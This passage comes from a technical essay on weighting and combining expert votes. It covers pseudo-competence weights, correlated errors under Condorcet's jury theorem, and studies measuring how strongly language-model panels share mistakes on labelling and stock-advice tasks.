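Sevüktekin and Singer prove a guarantee under two conditions. Every competence must lie between γ and 1 − γ for some fixed positive γ, which excludes experts who are almost always right or almost always wrong. Majority voting must also be consistent. They then replace the weights in the committee potential with those from pseudo-competence,

Φ̃ = Σ (p_i − 1/2) log(p̃_i/(1 − p̃_i)),

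and show that Φ̃/Φ tends to 1 as the committee grows. Since the new rule's error is at most exp(−Φ̃/2), this upper bound approaches the one for the optimal rule, in the sense that the ratio of the exponents tends to 1.

Their proof also gives bounds for a finite committee. Suppose every expert's competence is between 0.1 and 0.9. If, for each expert, the majority of the others is right at least 95% of the time, Φ̃ is at least 78% of Φ. If that majority is right at least 99% of the time, Φ̃ is at least 96% of Φ.

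Two rules with similar upper bounds on their error can still have different errors. However, a theorem of Gao and colleagues guarantees that any rule using estimated accuracies in place of the true ones achieves the optimal exponential rate if the total error in the logarithms of the estimates grows more slowly than the exponent. Pseudo-competences meet this requirement under Sevüktekin and Singer's two conditions if a fixed share of the experts also have competences at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

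The guarantee assumes that majority voting is consistent, so it applies where majority voting would eventually become reliable anyway. The new rule's benefit is that it needs fewer experts. When half the experts have competence 0.9 and half have competence 0.6, majority voting needs 58% more experts than the new rule in the limit.

The rule can also work where the guarantee does not apply, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes Φ̃ but no decision. For the sequence p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4√i), the majority that the rule relies on is right only 84% of the time in a large committee, so it is not consistent. But r_i is almost the same for every expert, so the formula multiplies every expert's lead over 1/2 by about 0.68. The weights therefore stay nearly proportional to the optimal ones, and with exact pseudo-competences the rule's error tends to zero.

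### When there are few questions

In practice the decision-maker has to estimate pseudo-competences from a limited number of votes. In the five-expert committee, the pseudo-competences of a strong and a weak expert differ by 0.134. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference after 100 questions is about 0.07, about half the difference, so the estimates will sometimes rank a weak expert above a strong one. The spectral method uses the agreement rates between pairs of experts, which separate the strong pair from the weak experts more clearly on the same votes.

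Log-odds weighting also gives infinite weight to an expert who happens to agree with the majority on every question. The linear weight p̃_i − 1/2 is safer because it cannot exceed 1/2, and it is proportional to the log-odds weight when p̃_i is near 1/2.

Berend and Kontorovich studied linear weights for competences that the decision-maker knows or estimates from true answers. They conjectured that, with known competences, linear weights never raise the probability of error by more than 1/16. The increase can get arbitrarily close to 1/16 in a committee of three where one expert is infallible and the other two have competence just above 3/4. Linear weights let those two overrule the infallible expert, and they are both wrong in almost one case in 16.

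They also compared the two kinds of weight in simulations with five experts, averaging over 100,000 trials. When they chose competences to make linear weights perform as badly as possible, log-odds weights did better than linear weights after about 13 questions with known answers. When they drew the competences uniformly between 0 and 1, this took about 60 questions. In that second setting, a Bayesian rule that adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each expert's record did better than both, but its prior was correct there.

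Theoretical guarantees require far more questions than this. For the five-expert committee, Berend and Kontorovich's theorem for estimated log-odds weights would need about 57,000 questions with known answers to guarantee an error below 0.55. Sevüktekin and Singer's theorem for estimated pseudo-competences adapts Berend and Kontorovich's argument.

For linear weights, Sevüktekin and Singer state two conditions under which the error tends to zero. The sum of (p_i − 1/2)², divided by √N, must grow without limit, and √N(p̄ − 1/2) must be at least √(log 2/8) = 0.29 in the limit. The second condition is meant to keep the majority better than chance, but its constant comes from a slip. For a vote with weights v_i, Hoeffding's inequality gives

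P(error) ≤ exp(−2[Σ(p_i − 1/2)v_i]² / Σv_i²).

If no weight is larger than 1/2 in size, Σv_i² is at most N/4, and the factor in front of the squared sum becomes 8/N. Sevüktekin and Singer also use 8/N for majority voting, where every weight is 1 and the correct factor is 2/N. Correcting the factor changes the constant to √(log 2/2) = 0.59, which raises the required average competence for 100 experts from 0.529 to 0.559. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, because by the normal approximation the majority of a large committee does better than chance for any positive constant.

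A more serious limitation is that the proof uses exact pseudo-competences, although the paper presents the result as covering experts who answer only a few questions each. With just one past question, experts who opposed the majority get a negative weight. If that majority was wrong, the rule counts the better experts' votes in reverse, and adding experts makes an error more likely. A few questions are enough only if the majority was very probably right on most of them.

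Their adaptive rule, which follows the majority until it reaches a chosen level of confidence, has a similar problem. The upper bound it guarantees on the probability of error after τ questions is at least the sum of all the differences between competence and pseudo-competence, plus N/√τ. For the five experts, that sum alone is 0.48. For 50 experts, guaranteeing a probability of error of at most 0.1 would take at least 250,000 questions, even if all the differences were zero. The decision-maker cannot calculate the differences from the votes either.

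### Simulations with 10 to 75 experts

Sevüktekin and Singer simulated committees of 10 to 75 experts and estimated the pseudo-competences from a million questions. They spaced the competences equally, either from 0.5 to 0.9 or from 0.15 to 0.9.

In the committees without bad experts, the new rule's error was almost the same as the optimal rule's at every size. Majority voting was also fairly accurate there, with an error of around 0.1 for the smallest committee. In the mixed committees, the new rule was clearly worse than the optimal rule when the committee was small and approached it as the committee grew. The published error of majority voting is between 0.37 and 0.40 for every size of mixed committee. By the normal approximation, the stated competences should give an error of about 0.43 with 10 experts and 0.31 with 75, so the published range is probably too narrow.

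The two committees of ten are almost equally informative. The upper bound on the optimal rule's error is 0.110 for the committee without bad experts and 0.107 for the mixed one, because an expert of competence 0.15 is as useful as one of competence 0.85 to someone who knows which is which. Not knowing competence therefore increases the probability of error much more in the mixed committee, where majority voting is only slightly better than a coin toss.

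The formula for pseudo-competence explains why the new rule does poorly with small mixed committees. The average competence is 0.525, so ten experts have an expected lead of only a quarter of a vote over an even split. Removing the expert of competence 0.9 lowers that lead by 0.4 of a vote and leaves the other nine worse than chance. That expert's pseudo-competence is about 0.46, so the rule counts the votes of the best expert, and of the second-best, in reverse. With 17 or more experts, removing any one member leaves the others better than chance, and all the weights have the correct sign.

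Sevüktekin and Singer also considered committees of up to 50 experts in which the best expert's competence approached 1 and the others' competences started at 0.5. Their rule fell further behind the optimal rule as the best expert's competence rose. This fits the limit on pseudo-competence, since no expert can appear more accurate than the majority of the others.

With a million questions, the standard error of a pseudo-competence is at most 0.0005, so these simulations show almost nothing about how hard it is to estimate. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.016. Several experts in the mixed committee of ten have pseudo-competences closer to 1/2 than that, so chance would largely determine the sign of their weights.

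## Votes that share errors, 1989 to 2026

The results so far assume that, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one expert's vote doesn't help predict another's. This assumption can fail even if the experts never confer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to each other. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly answer no. A mistaken theory they all learned would have the same effect, as would weather that gives them all a headache.

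A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes still aren't independent, because shared evidence, training and methods affect all the experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting correlation is usually positive, because one expert's error is a sign that the evidence may be misleading the others too. Language models from different companies may likewise learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

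The error correlation r is the correlation between two experts' being right or wrong on the same question. If both have competence p, they are both right with probability p² + rpq, where q = 1 − p. This equals p² when r = 0, as it does for independent votes. When r = 1, the two experts are always right or wrong together.

### Competence that changes from question to question

A convenient model gives each question its own competence π, the same for every expert. It might be 0.95 on an easy question and 0.2 on a misleading one. Given π, the experts vote independently, but π is unknown. A wrong vote suggests that π is low and that other votes on the same question are wrong too, so the votes are correlated over the whole set of questions.

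Suppose that π follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to π^(a−1)(1 − π)^(b−1). The average competence is then a/(a + b) and the error correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). To get chosen values of p and r, set

a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r.

Given π, a majority of three is right with probability 3π² − 2π³. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, averages this over the beta distribution and finds that the majority is right with probability

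p(p + r(1 − p))(3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r).

If three experts are each correct with probability 0.7, their majority is correct with probability 0.784 when their errors are independent and 0.714 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation reduces the gain over a single expert from 8.4 percentage points to 1.4.

For larger committees, the recursion for equal experts still helps. On a question with competence π, adding two experts to a committee of 2m − 1 raises the probability of a correct majority by

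(2π − 1) C(2m−1, m) (π(1 − π))^m.

The average of this quantity over the beta distribution is positive whenever the average competence is above 1/2, so each added pair still lowers the error. But the error now tends to the probability that π is below 1/2 rather than to zero, because on any one question a very large committee has a correct majority if π is above 1/2 and a wrong one if π is below 1/2. The table gives the probability of error for an average competence of 0.7.

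| Error correlation | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 11 | N = 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.078 | 0.000013 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.206 | 0.163 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.255 | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.281 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.272 |

A weak correlation matters little in a committee of three but a great deal in a large one. At r = 0.1, the probability that a majority of 101 experts is wrong is thousands of times what the formula for independent votes gives. At r = 0.5, there is hardly any reason to consult more than one expert.

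### The effective number of votes

In a committee of N equally competent experts, the share of correct votes has variance pq(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For independent experts the variance would be pq/N. The share of correct votes therefore varies as much as it would among

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent experts. This is the effective number of votes, a measure from survey sampling. However large the committee, it stays below 1/r, which is ten votes for a correlation of 0.1 and two for a correlation of 0.5.

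The effective number is only a rough guide to the majority's error, because it describes the spread of the votes and not the chance that fewer than half are correct. At r = 0.2, 101 experts have 4.8 effective votes. A majority of five independent experts of competence 0.7 would err with probability 0.163, while the beta model gives 0.186 for the 101 correlated experts.

### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the error

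For three experts, let s be the probability that two particular experts are both right, and t the probability that all three are. The majority is right with probability 3s − 2t. Competence p and correlation r determine s but not t. When p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, s is 0.595 and t can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.595, so the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.595 to 0.805.

The committee is at the lower end of the range, and worse than a single expert, if two of the experts are wrong whenever they disagree. The upper end requires two to be right in every disagreement, which makes the committee slightly better than a committee with independent votes. The beta model's 0.714 is one value in this range.

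Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, uses linear programming to calculate such limits on the majority's accuracy. For three jurors with p = 0.75 and r = 0.2, the limits are 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 0.844 for independent jurors. He also shows that the effect of pairwise correlation depends on what is assumed about correlations among three or more jurors. If these are all zero, a positive pairwise correlation always makes a competent jury less accurate. If the votes instead follow the distribution closest to independence, measured by squared differences, pairwise correlation does not affect the majority's accuracy.

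The source of the correlation also matters in large committees. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependent votes. In one, there is an opinion leader, and each other expert copies the leader with some probability. Suppose everyone has competence 0.7, and each follower copies the leader on half the questions and votes independently on the rest. The followers are right 85% of the time when the leader is right, but only 35% of the time when the leader is wrong. A very large committee almost always reaches the leader's answer, so its error tends to 0.3. Smaller committees do slightly better, with an error of 0.279 for three experts and 0.269 for seven.

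If followers copy the leader on only a quarter of the questions, they are still right 52.5% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority's probability of error tends to zero as the committee grows. The error correlation between two followers is then 0.0625. In the beta model, the same correlation would leave an error of about 0.05 however large the committee.

Theorems about correlated votes therefore need further conditions. According to Kaniovski, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation stays below a limit, which gets stricter as the committee grows. Pivato proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) that a suitable voting rule still converges to the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This requires new voters to have different sources of error, which is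 hard to guarantee if they all read the same reports.

### Agreement without competence

Correlated errors are especially troublesome for a decision-maker who sees only the votes. Suppose yes and no are again equally common, and there are two committees of three experts. In the first, the experts are independent and each has competence 0.9. In the second, each has competence 0.7 and the error correlation between any two is 0.57. In both committees, any two experts agree on 82% of questions, and all three agree on 73%. Each pattern of votes is as frequent in one committee as in the other, so the decision-maker could not tell which committee they have, however many questions they asked.

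The majority errs with probability 0.028 in the first committee and, under the beta model, 0.29 in the second. The formula that estimates competence from agreement rates gives 0.9 for every expert in both committees, because it counts all agreement as the result of competence.

If experts are equally competent, better than chance and not negatively correlated, two of them disagree with probability 2pq(1 − r), where p is each expert's probability of being right, q = 1 − p, and r is the correlation between their errors. For a given rate of disagreement, assuming independence (r = 0) therefore gives the highest estimate of competence. With four or more experts, how often the votes split in different ways gives some information about correlation, but using it requires assumptions about how the errors arise.

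### The ceiling set by shared evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why even a jury of unlimited size can be wrong. Condorcet's model assumes that jurors' votes are independent given the truth. In a courtroom, however, jurors see the same witnesses and documents, and Dietrich and List call this shared evidence the "latest common cause" of their votes. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

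Suppose that the evidence points to the true answer in 90% of cases and that each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.8. A single juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a majority of 11 with probability 0.89. More jurors can raise this only to 0.9, because they make it more certain what the evidence suggests but add no new evidence.

The same ceiling limits how certain a court can be after the vote. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is equally reliable in both cases, a unanimous guilty verdict from a thousand jurors makes guilt at most 90% certain. A court that requires 99% certainty could never convict on such evidence. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large enough margin of votes would always reach 99%.

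### The tension between independence and competence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are better than chance and that their errors are independent, and both assumptions must hold for the same set of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they are almost never justified together. Across all questions, economists are plausibly better than chance, but their votes are correlated because they share influences such as misleading evidence. Considering only questions on which those influences are the same restores independence. Among questions with a particular kind of misleading evidence, for example, one economist's error gives no further reason to expect another's, but the economists are likely to be wrong more often than right.

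Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which ignoring this problem leads to the wrong advice. Half the questions are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. A single expert is right 74% of the time. A very large committee is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so its accuracy tends to 50% as it grows. The decline is slow because 0.49 is close to one half. Accuracy is 74.2% for three experts, about 71% for 101 and about 51% for 10,001.

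Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the assumption that experts are competent on average with the condition that competence "tends to exceed" one half. This means that, for every ε above zero, a competence of 1/2 + ε must be at least as common as one of 1/2 − ε. Their example violates this condition because experts have a competence of 0.49 on half the questions and never have a competence of 0.51. They still assume that all experts have the same competence on a given question and vote independently once the shared influences are fixed.

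Under these conditions, adding two experts to a committee of odd size never makes the majority less accurate. The recursion for the beta model gives a short proof. The factor (π(1 − π))^m is the same at π = 1/2 + ε and π = 1/2 − ε, while 2π − 1 changes only in sign. The gain on questions with π = 1/2 + ε therefore cancels the loss on an equal number with π = 1/2 − ε, and any remaining questions with π = 1/2 + ε produce a net gain.

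As a committee grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, competence is 1 on 10% of questions, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. A single expert is right 57% of the time and a majority of three 58.7%, while the accuracy of a very large committee approaches 65%.

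This conclusion is more believable than infallibility, and Ladha had reached part of it in 1993, when he compared a majority with a single voter for beta and some other distributions. But because of the mirror-image ambiguity, the new condition is no easier to check from votes alone than the old one. The theorem also gives little help in deciding which committee sizes are worth paying for. In practice, it mainly shows that the ceiling depends on how many questions the experts find misleading. Better evidence or training can raise the ceiling, and Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion can too, even though it makes the experts' votes more alike.

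### Nine language models

With language models, researchers can measure error correlation directly, because they can put thousands of questions with known answers to the same panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In three of the data sets, 100 people had answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. In the fourth data set, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses to a request. Kohli used 1,000 questions from each data set.

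To predict the accuracy of independent votes, Kohli divided the questions in the first three data sets into three difficulty levels by how much the human annotators disagreed. He estimated how often each model gave each answer at each level, then simulated models that made errors at the same rates but independently.

| Data set | Effective votes | Predicted for independent votes | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene | Accuracy weights | Best single model |
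|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39, and the majority was 22 percentage points less accurate than expected if errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

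The 22 points measure how badly the independence assumption fails, and a better voting rule might not be able to recover them. The three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, and ten levels explained 13.5%, but these levels rely on human disagreement, which is an imperfect measure of how difficult a question is for a language model. Some questions that people find easy may mislead most models. In the beta model, these questions would have a low π, and no rule that treats the models alike could identify them from the votes.

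Kohli emphasises that the panel was hardly better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other three data sets. But a decision-maker can follow the best model only after finding out which one it is. The average model was right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions, so majority voting gained 4.5 percentage points over a model chosen at random.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the answers or the randomness of the output had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

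### Why better weights recovered so little

Dawid and Skene's method did worse than majority voting on MNLI, which Kohli attributes to correlated errors. The method tends to overrate models that share mistakes, because it treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it recovered about 11% of the gap between majority voting and the independent prediction.

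Weighting each model by its measured accuracy helped even less, although calculating these weights requires knowing the correct answers. On MNLI, the models' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so even the five least accurate models had more combined weight than the four most accurate. The weights could therefore change the decision only on the 11 questions where the vote was tied, which makes the gain of 0.2 points unsurprising. Because the models were so similar in accuracy, log-odds weights would have made almost no difference either.

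This result is consistent with the large gain that Rozza and colleagues found for estimated weights, because their models differed far more in accuracy. Weights can correct for differences in competence but not for an error that nearly every expert makes.

Kohli also tried weights that account for the correlations, again estimated using correct answers. These weights raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Nine models have 36 pairwise correlations to estimate, and the best weights can be sensitive to small errors in those estimates.

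### Twenty-eight models on four tasks

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied yes-or-no questions, which are closer to the basic model. They asked 28 AI models to check factual claims against evidence, and to check solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers that might repeat popular misconceptions. Each model judged 1,557 items four times, giving 174,384 votes.

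They used a different measure of correlation. In their model, every vote depends on a hidden score that follows a normal curve, and the expert approves if the score falls below a certain value. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two experts' scores. A majority of unlimited size then errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

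Among downloadable models from different families, the average latent correlation was 0.58 for items that deserved approval and 0.60 for those that did not. For experts of competence 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 in Kohli's main test. By the formula, a committee of such experts has an error probability of at least 0.139, compared with 0.2 for a single expert. The correlation varied widely between pairs, and over most of the measured range this minimum would lie between 0.04 and 0.18. Li and Hai had to exclude pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because the correlation for those pairs cannot be estimated reliably.

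Asking the same model three times was of almost no use. The median latent correlation between repeated answers was 1.00.

Li and Hai also tested whether knowing the correlations helps to predict a committee's performance. They estimated the correlations from half of the items and used them to predict the losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections on the other half. These predictions accounted for 96.7% of the variation in losses between committees, rules and costs, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence.

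The benefit for actual decisions was smaller. Li and Hai chose how many approvals to require based on the relative loss from the two kinds of error. A simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 in their units. Choosing the number under the independence assumption lowered this to 52.50, and accounting for correlation lowered it to 50.77. Over four fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the unequal losses and the models' individual error rates. All these choices used items with known answers, so an unsupervised rule could not make them in the same way.

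The correlation between votes can also depend on which answer is correct. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of a good proposal than approval by a smaller majority if experts share errors more strongly on bad proposals than on good ones.

### Models that nearly always say yes

Zhang measured an even stronger correlation among three models (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) that gave daily advice to buy or sell 24 large American stocks. On the 177 occasions when all three gave advice and the outcome was known, the average error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

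The models' answer was nearly always "buy", so they were all correct when a stock rose and all wrong when it fell. A strong shared leaning towards one answer is enough to produce such a correlation, even if the models reach that answer in different ways. The sample covers less than a year and mostly technology stocks, whose prices tend to move together, so 0.96 is not a typical value for language models. The result still shows that models from three companies can amount to a single vote on a question that matters to their users.

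### What remains open about human experts

These studies show that the language models on the tested panels were far from independent, and that choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Kohli notes that later models may share fewer errors. Zhang cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 300 models and found the strongest error correlations among the larger and more accurate ones.

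None of the three studies measured a panel of human professionals. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies an error correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. However, he simulated these panels by drawing answers from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer. If most of them made the same mistake, the mistake counted as correct, and the models that disagreed with it counted as wrong. The comparison therefore cannot detect the shared human error that matters most here.

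Some of the models' apparent errors may also be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. On 22 of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine models got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the answer marked correct. Ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Surgeons who look at the same scan and follow the same guidelines may make the same errors for those reasons, but they also differ in training and experience. Measuring how correlated their errors are requires cases in which the true answer later became known, and the hospital in the opening example has no record of such cases.
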